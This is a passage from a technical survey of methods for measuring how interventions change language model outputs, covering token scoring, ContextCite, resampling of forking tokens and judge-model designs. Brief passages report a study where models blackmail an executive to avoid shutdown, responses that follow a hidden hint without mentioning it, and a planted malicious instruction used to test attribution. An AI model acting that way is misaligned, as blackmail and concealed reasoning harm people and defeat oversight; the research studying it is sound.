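Now suppose that the intervention acts on the severity of the defects instead of the recommendation. "Minor" falls from 0.90 to 0.05 and "major" takes the rest. In both conditions, the model writes "now" with probability 0.90 after "minor" and 0.05 after "major". When it writes freely, the chance that it recommends release is

baseline: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815

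intervention: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

The intervention cuts the share of memos that recommend release from 82% to 9%. In the fixed text, however, "minor" always comes before "now", so "now" has a probability of 0.90 in both conditions and its margin over "not" stays at 2.20. The only change in the scores is the 2.89-nat drop at "minor". A researcher who scored just the final sentence would miss it and conclude that the intervention had no effect.

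*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related problem in training, in which a model given the correct earlier tokens can get the later ones right without having learned to make the crucial early decision. Scores after an unlikely token also describe text the model would hardly ever write. In one check in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), researchers supplied a paragraph break that the model would have produced with a probability of at most 0.0008. They therefore treated the break as a strong cue and what followed as atypical of the model's behaviour.

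*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) measured the size of this problem for methods that edit single facts in a model. Studies of these methods usually supply the new answer token by token and check whether the edited model predicts each token. The table gives the average share of matching tokens for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, with task instructions in the prompt and the same limit on answer length in both columns.

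| Editing method | Answer supplied | Model writes freely |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| MEMIT | 90.7% | 78.6% |
| WISE | 83.8% | 59.2% |
| GRACE | 41.2% | 3.6% |

Supplying the answer made every method look better, because an early mistake could not lead to others. The study's main comparison shows a larger gap, with success of about 96% in the usual tests and 38.5% in realistic ones. Much of that gap arises because the usual tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later errors.

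For the release memo, one remedy is to score the original and the reversed memo in full, with each token conditioned on the earlier words of its own memo. For the two decisive tokens alone, the margin of the original over the reversed memo falls from log(0.90 × 0.90) − log(0.10 × 0.95) = 2.14 to log(0.05 × 0.90) − log(0.95 × 0.95) = −3.00, a change that the margin at "now" did not show.

The other 398 tokens are the same in both memos, but their scores may not cancel. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared texts that differed in one or a few words and calculated how much of the difference in perplexity came from those words. In three of their four language tasks, the differing words explained at most about half of the difference, and even full stops sometimes contributed. So it is worth checking how much of a whole-text margin comes from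 the decisive tokens. The remedy also depends on guessing how the model would word a reversal. Without a good guess, the researcher has to let the model write new continuations.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned the scoring of a fixed response into a general five-step method for finding which parts of a context led to a statement.

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences, and have the model respond with all of them present. This response stays fixed.
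2. Keep each source with probability one half, delete the others, and compute the probability f of the original response. Repeat this n times with new random choices.
3. Convert each f to a *logit*, log(f/(1 − f)). A logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a *surrogate model*, a simple formula that predicts the logit from the list of sources present. The formula is b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vⱼ is 1 if source j is present and 0 if it is not.
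5. Use the weights w₁ to w_d as the attribution scores.

A method called LASSO chooses the weights. If gᵢ is the logit in the i-th trial and ĝᵢ the formula's prediction, it minimises

Σᵢ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term penalises weights other than zero, with a strength λ that the researcher sets, so most sources end up with a weight of exactly zero. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to estimate the weights of 98 sentences, which ordinary regression could not do with so few observations. The penalty works if only a few sources affect each statement, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for most statements in summaries and answers to questions.

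Deleting several sources at once also helps when two sentences state the same fact. Removing either one alone may change nothing, but a quarter of random trials remove both.

Two measures test the scores. The *top-k drop* is the total fall in the response's log-probability after the k highest-scoring sources are removed. A larger drop means the method identified more influential sources. For the *linear datamodeling score*, a researcher makes new random deletions and, for each one, adds up the scores of the remaining sources. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response, so it is 1 if the sums rank all the deletions correctly.

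Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models on news summaries and two sets of questions. Even with only 32 deletions, it matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients, embedding similarity and removing one source at a time. When they planted a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite gave it the highest score more than 95% of the time.

These tests measure the probability of a text, so they have the same problems as the total drop. For a 400-token memo, f is so small that the logit is almost equal to log f. A source that slightly affects the style of every token can then outrank the source that decides the recommendation. ContextCite can instead score a single statement, given the response before it. This keeps the style of the background out of the score but brings back the problem of forcing. In the release memo, a test report that calls both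 defects minor would get credit for the sentence "Both are minor" and very little for the recommendation that depends on it.

### When the model already knows the answer

If a model learned a passage's facts in training, removing that passage may barely lower the probability of the response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested ContextCite and three other methods. The researchers fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts, then asked multiple-choice questions with six passages as context, three from those texts and three from outside the fine-tuning data.

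The ranking of the passages changed considerably after fine-tuning. The overlap between the rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means the same order and the top places count most. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.3, so the lowest overlap was close to chance. Some of the change may be noise because ContextCite's deletions are random, and repeated runs on an unchanged model would show how much. The researchers also adapted each method to predict whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

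Redundant passages cause the same difficulty even without fine-tuning. For the original Qwen3-32B, the passage ContextCite ranked highest provided, on its own, 57% of the accuracy gain from all six passages, but removing it from the six lost only 7% of that gain. The top-k drop can't reveal this problem because it is also measured by removing passages.

This matters more for explaining where an answer came from than for detecting whether removing the passage changed it. If the model still gives the same recommendation from memory, a drop near zero is the correct result, but it doesn't show that the passage fails to support the recommendation.

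### What a changed token implies about the probabilities

Sometimes only the finished texts are available, and the question is whether a changed answer shows that the probabilities moved substantially. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) faced this problem in *ProvenAI* because their software did not return token probabilities. Their system removes one retrieved document at a time, has the model answer again, and compares the words and citations of the two answers. They proved a lower bound on the KL divergence when the answer changes under greedy decoding.

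Let w be the original answer's token at the first position where the two answers differ. Suppose the model was confident in w, giving it a probability p₀(w) of at least 1 − ε for some ε below ½.

1. Without the document, greedy decoding chose another token, so that token was at least as probable as w. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so p₁(w) is at most ½.
2. The probability of w therefore fell by at least ½ − ε.
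3. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of that fall:

KL ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

The bound is 0.32 nats at ε = 0.1 and approaches 0.5 nats as ε approaches zero. In the example where "now" fell from 0.90 to 0.05, the actual divergence is 2.38 nats, well above the bound.

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the document had no influence, because probabilities can move a long way without changing the first choice. If the probability of w falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of its only rival rises from 0.1 to 0.4, greedy decoding still picks w. Faizan and Alharthi use this example and report a divergence of 0.092 nats, but the formula gives 0.226.

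The bound is weakest where small interventions are most likely to matter. When "minor" leads "major" by 52.5% to 47.5%, ε is 0.475 and the bound is only 0.00125 nats, so a tiny shift can reverse the memo's conclusion. A divergence of 0.226 nats can leave an answer unchanged while a far smaller one changes it, so no single threshold on KL divergence separates interventions that change the answer from those that don't. Under the proof, any difference in wording also counts as a changed answer, even a synonym.

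The proof comes with little experimental evidence on influence. The full validation run covered 7,405 questions with document removal disabled, because removal would have needed about 11 passes per question. The reported influence score of zero is a result of that setting. Faizan and Alharthi instead describe one question, about whether two film-makers had the same nationality. Removing documents one by one gave a mean influence of 0.97 out of 1, and the system labelled seven uncited documents as influential. A score that high means the answers shared almost no words, which could result from rewording as easily as from a change from yes to no.

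### Measuring the direction of a change

KL divergence has no direction. If the chance of "release" starts at 50%, a rise to 80% and a fall to 20% both give 0.22 nats. The *targeted persuasion score* of Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, adds a direction by measuring whether a context moves the model's answers towards a chosen target:

score = W(p₀, target) − W(p₁, target)

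W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest amount of probability that must move between answers to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by the distance between the answers. The researcher sets these distances. In the basic version, every wrong answer is equally far from the target, and the score is the increase in the target's probability. With "release" as the target, the two changes above score 0.3 and −0.3.

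Other costs can reflect that some answers are closer than others. Suppose that moving probability from "release now" to "hold" costs 1, and that "release after a fix" lies halfway between them. With "hold" as the target, consider this change:

| Condition | Release now | Release after a fix | Hold | Distance from "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Intervention | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

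The score is 0.35, while the basic version gives 0.10 because it does not count the large move towards the conditional recommendation. The score depends on the chosen costs, so the researcher should set them in advance.

The score can detect shifts that greedy answers miss. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, asked for a rating from 0 to 9, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. Measured by the score, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle across four model sizes. The greedily decoded ratings did not show this pattern.

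The method needs a finite list of answers, so it suits ratings and multiple-choice questions better than memos. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues also looked only at the next token's probabilities, which can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token. For the release memo, a researcher could have the model finish the memo and then choose from a list of verdicts. But if the memo is the fixed baseline text, it already contains a recommendation to release, and the model's choice will probably follow that recommendation whatever the intervention would have made the model write.

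## Resampling to find the tokens that decide the answer

Scoring a fixed text shows how probable each token is, but it can't show what the model would have written after a different one. To find out, researchers have the model write new endings:

1. Cut the response just before a chosen position.
2. Add either the original token or an alternative.
3. Have the model continue many times from each version.
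4. Extract the answer from every continuation.
5. Compare the answers after the original token with the answers after the alternative.

For a particular answer, such as "release", the effect of the original token is a difference in rates:

effect = share of "release" after the original token − share of "release" after the alternative

Suppose, as before, that the model recommends release in 90% of memos after "minor" and in 5% after "major". The effect of "minor" is then 85 percentage points. Opening the memo with "We" instead of "The" would probably have an effect near zero. With 30 continuations for each word, the standard error can be as high as 13 points, which is small enough to detect the effect of "minor" but too large to tell a 10-point effect from chance.

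An intervention can change the answer by changing how often the model takes each branch or what it writes afterwards. In the earlier example, the intervention cut the probability of "minor" from 0.90 to 0.05 but did not change the release rates after each branch, 90% and 5%. Multiplying the 0.85 fall in probability by the 0.85 difference between those rates gives about 72 percentage points, which is the whole drop in the overall release rate (from 81.5% to 9.25%). Explaining an intervention therefore requires measuring both the token probabilities and the answer rates after each branch, with and without the intervention.

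### Following the answer through a response

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of forking tokens and tested it on GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model wrote one response to each question. At every position in the response, the researchers then tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each token. A second model extracted the answers.

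This gives two kinds of *outcome distribution*. The first, oₜ,w, is the distribution of final answers when token w stands at position t. The second averages over the tokens that the model might choose there:

oₜ = Σ_w p(w) oₜ,w

To find sudden shifts, Bigelow and colleagues calculated the distance from each oₜ to the distribution at the start of the response. They fitted a *change-point model* to these distances, which divides the series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates where the breaks are. They counted a response as having a break if the model gave at least one break more than nine times the probability of none. They found breaks in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of responses to maths and knowledge questions, and no responses to a simple coin-flip task.

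One question depended on which American actress was born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other forks were much less obvious. In one maths problem, the most common answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by".

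A change-point model can miss a fork when the response takes the more likely branch. In the release memo, writing "minor" raises the release rate only from 81.5% to 90%, although "major" would have lowered it to 5%. Bigelow and colleagues therefore also compared each alternative with the original token. They counted an alternative as a fork if the distance between the two outcome distributions exceeded 0.6, which for two possible answers means a shift of about 42 percentage points. They estimated that the average chance of generating a response without sampling such a token was only 13% to 33%, depending on the task.

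That estimate may be too low. The study weighted each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already produces probable continuations more often. A few short continuations can then dominate the result, making it noisier than you would expect from 30 draws. Using the plain share of continuations that reach each answer seems safer.

### Why high entropy also marks synonyms

Finding forks from the token probabilities alone would take far less computing than resampling. A common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has probability 1 and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5. But entropy can be just as high when the choice is between synonyms as when it is between opposite conclusions. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) give the example of a choice between "company" and "company's" that had high entropy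 but made no difference to the answer.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, separate the two parts of the problem. They define the *forking value* of a position as the variance of the success rate over the model's possible next tokens, and prove that it equals

C × κ

where C = 1 − Σ p² is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, and κ is half the average squared difference in success rate when they do. C comes directly from the token probabilities, but estimating κ takes continuations. The same formula works with the rate of "release" in place of success.

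| Choice | Probabilities | Release rates | Entropy | C | Forking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "company" / "company's" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 80% / 80% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "minor" / "major" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 90% / 5% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.181 |
| "minor" / "major" | 0.99 / 0.01 | 90% / 5% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

Entropy can't distinguish the first two rows, but it correctly gives the last row a low score, since the model hardly ever writes "major" there. The forking value can never exceed the entropy, so a position with almost no entropy contributes almost nothing to the variation in answers within one condition.

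Pang and colleagues use entropy only to choose which positions to test. They take the five positions with the highest entropy, try three alternatives at each, and sample ten continuations per alternative. A position counts as a fork if more than half of the continuations from any one alternative end in a different answer from the original response. They applied the method to models that judge whether two figures in financial documents refer to the same fact. The forks included choices between "2024" and "2023" and between "different" and "consistent".

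This rule solves the synonym problem only if the original answer is stable. Suppose the model recommends release in 40% of its memos, and the original memo is one of them. About 60% of new continuations will reach a different recommendation whichever token comes first, so even "company's" can be wrongly counted as a fork. Sampling continuations after the original token too, and subtracting the share that reach a different recommendation, removes this error.

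### Replacing whole sentences

Resampling sentences instead of tokens leaves fewer positions to test. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations with each sentence of a response in place and 100 from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. Many replacements mean the same as the original and reveal little about its importance, so the researchers set these aside. They define the *counterfactual importance* of a sentence as

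KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

The researchers tested a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than calculations did. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was likely to give the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, which greatly raised the chance of the correct answer, 19. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, they missed this change.

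The weak step is deciding which replacements are different. Bogdan and colleagues compared embeddings and counted a replacement as different if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8. That was the median in their data, so about half of all replacements counted as different by construction. For the release memo, such a filter could remove exactly the sentences that matter. Suppose the model writes 100 replacements for "The team should now release version 4.2":

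| Replacements | Similarity to the original | Recommendation | Counted as different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 near copies | 0.97 | release | no |
| 30 thorough rewrites | 0.65 | release | yes |
| 10 reversals | 0.95 | do not release | no |

Only the 30 rewrites go into the comparison. They all recommend release, so the sentence appears unimportant. Sorting the replacements by recommendation would fix this. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate also becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements count as different.

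A model may also put back what the researcher took out. If "Both are minor" is removed, the model may write "neither is serious" a sentence later, and the original claim will seem unimportant. In the follow-up paper *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the content stayed out of the rest of the response. They studied a scenario in which models blackmail an executive who is about to shut them down. Without this requirement, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, but with it, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important and sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect.

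Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten replacements usually changed the outcome very little, whereas replacements the model wrote itself sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The model tended to ignore or quickly overwrite text it would not have produced. A small effect from a handwritten replacement is therefore weak evidence that the original sentence was unimportant.

### Resuming, repeating and re-feeding

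Restarting a model in the middle of a response adds its own noise. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate vectors for every token so far. Most resampling studies give the model the text again as a new prompt instead of reusing these vectors. The server then recomputes them, adding numbers in a different order, which causes the same kind of rounding differences as a change in batch size.

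Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the consequences on GSM8K problems. The experiment chose positions where the top two tokens were fairly close in probability, and estimated the effect of the chosen token on the rate of correct answers. In the main setting, each estimate used four continuations after the chosen token and four after the best alternative. Every estimate came from three passes with the same random seeds:

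1. resume from the state stored while the model wrote the response;
2. repeat the first pass exactly;
3. clear the stored state and re-feed the text.

Two estimates disagreed if their signs differed, with zero counted as a separate sign. The percentages cover positions where at least one pass gave a nonzero effect. Matteson also selected all tokens with an estimated effect of at least 50 points in either direction and measured the overlap between the selections by Jaccard similarity.

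| Setting | Disagreement, re-feeding | Disagreement, repeat | Overlap, re-feeding | Overlap, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (636 positions) | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 8 continuations | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 16 continuations | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Greedy continuations | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
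| Phi-4-mini | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The kernels in the last row apply the fix that Thinking Machines tested on the Feynman prompt. With these kernels, all three passes gave identical results, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the disagreements. That run was smaller and compared 106 positions.

These rates overstate the problem, because only 3.9% of the re-fed estimates in the main setting changed sign. Most of the other changes were to or from zero, which happens easily when four continuations allow only steps of 25 points. The choice of positions also favours a large gap between re-feeding and repetition, because a position could enter the comparison only because re-feeding made its estimate nonzero. Among positions with a nonzero effect in the first pass, the gap was 11.7 points instead of 18.7. Re-feeding was also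 run only once, so the consistency of its results is unknown.

Averaging reduces this noise because the errors go in both directions. In the main setting, re-feeding shifted the average effect by only −1.1 points (95% interval −2.9 to 0.6). Selecting tokens doesn't benefit in the same way, as an example with four invented tokens shows.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Average | Selected at 50 points |
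|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | A and C |
| Second pass | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | B and D |

The average is the same, but the selections share no tokens. A study can therefore report that planning sentences matter more than calculations on average over many responses, and still be wrong about which token decided a particular response.

Matteson recommends using batch-invariant kernels where they are available, resuming from the stored state otherwise, and reporting the result of an exact repeat in either case. For steering or fine-tuning, resuming from the stored state would mix the two conditions, because that state comes from the model without the intervention. Re-feeding the text in both conditions with batch-invariant kernels avoids this, but it doesn't remove sampling error. With four continuations per side and rates near 50%, the standard error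 of an effect is 35 percentage points, and getting an identical result from the same seeds doesn't reduce it.

### What resampling costs

Testing three alternatives at every position of the 400-token release memo, with 30 draws each, takes

400 × 3 × 30 = 36,000 continuations

Five preselected positions need 5 × 3 × 30 = 450 continuations. Continuing after the original tokens as well adds 12,000 continuations if every position is tested, or 150 for the five positions. Running both conditions doubles all of these counts. A continuation from a random position averages about 200 tokens, so the 36,000 continuations total about 7.2 million tokens. A memo twice as long would need four times as many tokens, because it has twice as many positions and its continuations are twice as long on average.

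Bigelow and colleagues needed only about one million tokens per response, partly because many positions have no alternative token with a probability above 5%. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew 64 continuations at every token of 1,610 maths responses, stopping early only when a response seemed unable to recover the correct answer. This took 4,047 hours of A100 graphics processor time, or about two and a half hours per response.

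Binary search can reduce the number of continuations needed. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that splits a response, estimates the success rate at the split, and keeps dividing the parts where the rate changes sharply. Finding one fork in 400 tokens takes about nine splits, or roughly 300 continuations at 30 draws each. The search can miss forks if the rate rises and then falls back, because the rates at the two ends of that stretch are similar. It also measures the rate only along the response that the model wrote. In the original memo it would probably miss "minor", which raises the release rate by only 8.5 points. In a memo where the model wrote "major", the rate would fall from 81.5% to 5%, so it makes sense to search the response whose answer changed.

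### Choosing positions, and what a shortlist misses

Entropy is a reasonable starting point for a shortlist. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B-Base, the 20% of positions with the highest entropy held 68% of the forking value in correct responses and 63% in wrong ones. About a third of the forking value is therefore at lower-entropy positions, and 20% of the release memo is still 80 positions, far more than five.

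An entropy shortlist probably misses fewer decisive tokens than Ko and colleagues' results suggest. They looked for tokens at which the chance of a correct answer dropped sharply, and in 9% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, the model had chosen the token with a probability above 99%. An entropy shortlist would skip all of these, but most are probably false alarms. A token with a probability that high can lower the success rate by at most one point, because the rate just before it already reflects what follows, and the study's threshold was at least 18 points. At a true success rate of 50%, the study's test would raise a false alarm about every 360 tokens, so a long response can easily contain one by chance.

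The remedy is to test every selected token again with new continuations. Ko and colleagues did this for the first drop in each incorrect response. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of grade-school problems, new continuations were correct 60% of the time when they started just before the token and 23% when they started just after it, so many of the drops in that set were real.

Entropy has a more serious limitation when the aim is to explain an intervention. If the probability of "minor" falls from 0.999 to 0.001 and another token takes nearly all of the rest, entropy is close to zero in both conditions, even though the divergence between them is very large. A better shortlist therefore starts with the positions where scoring the fixed response shows the largest divergence, and adds a few with high entropy. Doing this for one response from each condition also covers forks that appear in only one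 of the two responses.

Choosing words that look important is less reliable, because a word few readers would choose, such as "Okay", can have a large effect. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced only the first word of a model's reasoning and kept the next 199 tokens fixed. When "To" replaced "Okay" or "Alright", the rest of one small model's reasoning shrank from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the main effect was on length.

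Some interventions change the answer without any single token deciding it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer openings of these responses into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole response, so replacing any one sentence would have shown little of the hint's effect.

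## Asking a judge model whether the answer differs

A judge model can read the hundreds of continuations that resampling produces and decide what each one recommends. It needs only the finished texts, and unlike an embedding, it can follow an instruction to ignore wording and focus on the recommendation. Its reliability depends on the question and on what else is in the prompt.

### Four designs

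The table shows what each design should produce for the release memo if the judge does its task properly.

| Design | The judge's task | Original and reworded | Original and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | rate the quality of each memo alone | similar scores | similar scores |
| Pair comparison | say whether the answers differ | same | different |
| Blind extraction | record one memo's verdict at a time | "release now" twice | "release now", "do not release" |
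| Marked-up difference | say whether the marked edits change the answer | nearly every word marked | two words marked |

Scoring each output separately is the weakest design for this purpose, because the reversed memo is as clear and complete as the original and may deserve the same score. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 403 pairs of responses. One response in each pair used the user's earlier messages correctly, and the other contained a deliberate mistake, such as following a requirement that the user had since dropped. Judges that scored each response alone rated the correct one higher in 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%, so nearly all the failures were ties. Judges that saw both responses side by side preferred the correct one in 89.0% of pairs.

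A judge model can also give close scores to texts that differ greatly in substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models each write a legal judgment for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examining committee gave the texts 8, 30 and 37 points out of 100. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave them 85, 90 and 88. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every text zero and GPT-4o gave every text 28. The disagreement is very large, though the test covered only three texts and one older judge, and the committee knew that AI had written the texts.

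Comparing a pair works better if the judge is asked the right question. Asking how similar two texts are has the same problem as embeddings. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio et al., 2026) had seven models score the similarity of Wikipedia excerpts that differed in one sentence. When the difference was an added "not" in a text of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 16% that high. High scores are reasonable because the texts are nearly identical, but a detector that reported a change below 90 would catch 1% of these negations with GPT-5.6 Sol and 84% with GPT-4o. It is better to ask directly whether the answer differs and to include the written definition of a change in the prompt.

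In blind extraction, the judge reads one response without knowing its condition and picks a verdict from a fixed list. A program then compares the verdicts. Because the judge sees only one response at a time, it can't favour the first or second, and nothing in the prompt suggests that a difference exists. However, an error on either response can create a false difference. If the judge misreads 3% of memos at random, about 6% of pairs with the same answer may appear to differ.

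Without a fixed list, the comparison can find differences between identical documents. In one of Aksoy and colleagues' tests, the model Gemma 4 extracted free-form statements, and a program looked for exact matches. Identical documents scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because Gemma worded the same fact differently on each pass. For one sentence about a ship, Gemma gave the subject as "Stork" the first time and "the half-built sloop" the second.

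A marked-up diff suits texts that are almost the same. *VersionRAG* (2025) used one to write test questions about amendments to laws, which often change a single term in a very long document. The prompt included instructions to skip trivial edits and not to invent amendments. For the reworded memo, a word-level diff would mark nearly everything, so it wouldn't help. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) instead has a model copy one text and put markers around the passages that differ in meaning. This seems less promising for long responses, because Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) found in *SwissGov-RSD* that models did poorly at marking such differences in long related documents in different languages, compared with single sentences.

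Markup may also help a judge find a change without helping it decide whether the change matters. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the relevant parts of the conversation, the share of mistakes that four judges recognised rose by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points.

Blind extraction is the best main method for the release memo because the possible verdicts are known in advance. Pair comparison is more useful for open-ended answers, and markup is a quick extra check when two responses differ in only a few words.

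### The material-difference study

Tannenbaum's study of context removal compared pairs of answers by what the reader would do. It used 90 conversations from a commercial collection and 90 from PRISM, a public one. GPT-5.4 mini answered the final message of each conversation three times: with the full conversation, with the final message alone, and with the final message plus a summary, at most 160 words long, of the earlier turns. The summary was written without access to the final message, so it could not be tailored to that message.

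GPT-5.5 then read the conversation and the three answers, labeled A, B and C at random in each case. It scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it satisfied the request, and judged whether each pair differed materially. A difference was material if it could lead the user to act differently because the answers recommended or concluded different things, met different constraints, provided different deliverables, or handled refusals and clarifying questions differently. Differences only in style or amount of detail did not count.

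| Compared with the full conversation | Final message alone | Final message and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Materially different answers (95% interval) | 44.7% (33.8% to 56.1%) | 30.8% (20.2% to 42.1%) |
| Loss in satisfaction score (95% interval) | 0.49 (0.32 to 0.67) | 0.01 (−0.12 to 0.13) |

The summary almost closed the gap in satisfaction, yet nearly a third of the answers still differed materially. Averaging explains part of this, because better and worse answers cancel out. But the full-conversation and summary answers also received equal scores in about 80% of cases. Even if all the other cases had a material difference, about 11% of all cases must have had one despite equal scores. This can easily happen when a request has several good answers, such as when two answers recommend different laptops that both suit the buyer.

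With the final message alone, the recommendation or conclusion changed in 26.7% of cases, clarification or refusal in 14.4%, and compliance with a constraint in 10.6%. A case can belong to more than one category. The overall rate was 68.5% in the commercial collection and 35.4% in PRISM, so the combined rate of 44.7% depends heavily on the mix of conversations.

To check the judge's consistency, Tannenbaum repeated 48 cases with the labels in a different order. The judge reached the same decision on the full conversation against the final message in 91.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.83:

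κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 50%, so the judge achieved 83% of the possible improvement over chance. For the summary comparison, agreement was 85.4% and kappa was 0.70, perhaps because those answers were closer. Neither figure shows that the decisions were correct, since no person checked them. The random labels also can't always hide which answer was written without the earlier conversation, for example when it asks which laptops the user means.

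The bigger problem is that the study generated only one answer per condition. Two answers to the same full conversation would sometimes differ materially, and both percentages include this chance variation. If the summary preserved everything that mattered, the 30.8% could be just the repeat floor, the rate at which repeated answers differ by chance. The fall of 13.9 points from one comparison to the other (95% interval 4.9 to 24.1) is firmer evidence that the summary restored something useful, because both comparisons use the same full-conversation answer. Measuring the floor would have required 180 extra generations, one more full-conversation answer in each case, under a fourth label.

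### Judging the whole response or its parts

A judge that reads a long response may overlook a single error in it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested this with records of AI research agents at work and the reports they wrote. A model inserted one local error into each text, such as a citation that did not support its claim, and two annotators checked each edit in a colour-coded diff. A judge detected the error if it scored the original higher than the edited version, and ties counted as misses. The best judges detected 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of errors in reports.

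Four judges also scored single steps of the reasoning and single passages of the reports, using the same kind of marking scheme.

| Judge | Reasoning: whole record | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole text | Report: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

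Judging the whole text at once tended to miss local errors, including repeated searches, missing evidence and unclear writing. Judging it part by part did worse on failures that are visible only in context, such as a report that drifts off topic or an agent that summarises its findings without adjusting its search. For example, if an intervention made the release memo drift towards version 4.3, each paragraph might look fine on its own.

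It therefore makes sense to record the answer from the whole response and then check important passages separately. The gain from separate checks may be smaller in practice than in the table, because the judges in the experiment were given the altered part to score. An ordinary detector would have to check every part, and each check could raise a false alarm. The experiment did not measure false alarms on unaltered texts.

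*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar weakness with naturally occurring errors. One judge caught 57% of responses with a single marked error and 96% of those with three or more. A memo with one reversed recommendation is closer to the single-error responses.

### What the judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the information given to a judge while keeping the judge and its main instructions the same. In one test, three judges checked 1,100 claims that humans had labeled. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 when they were given only the claim and 0.775 to 0.795 when they were also given the source document. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the source than the cheapest judge did with it.

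Extra material can also do harm. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for factual errors in sentences from news summaries.

| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A correct reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

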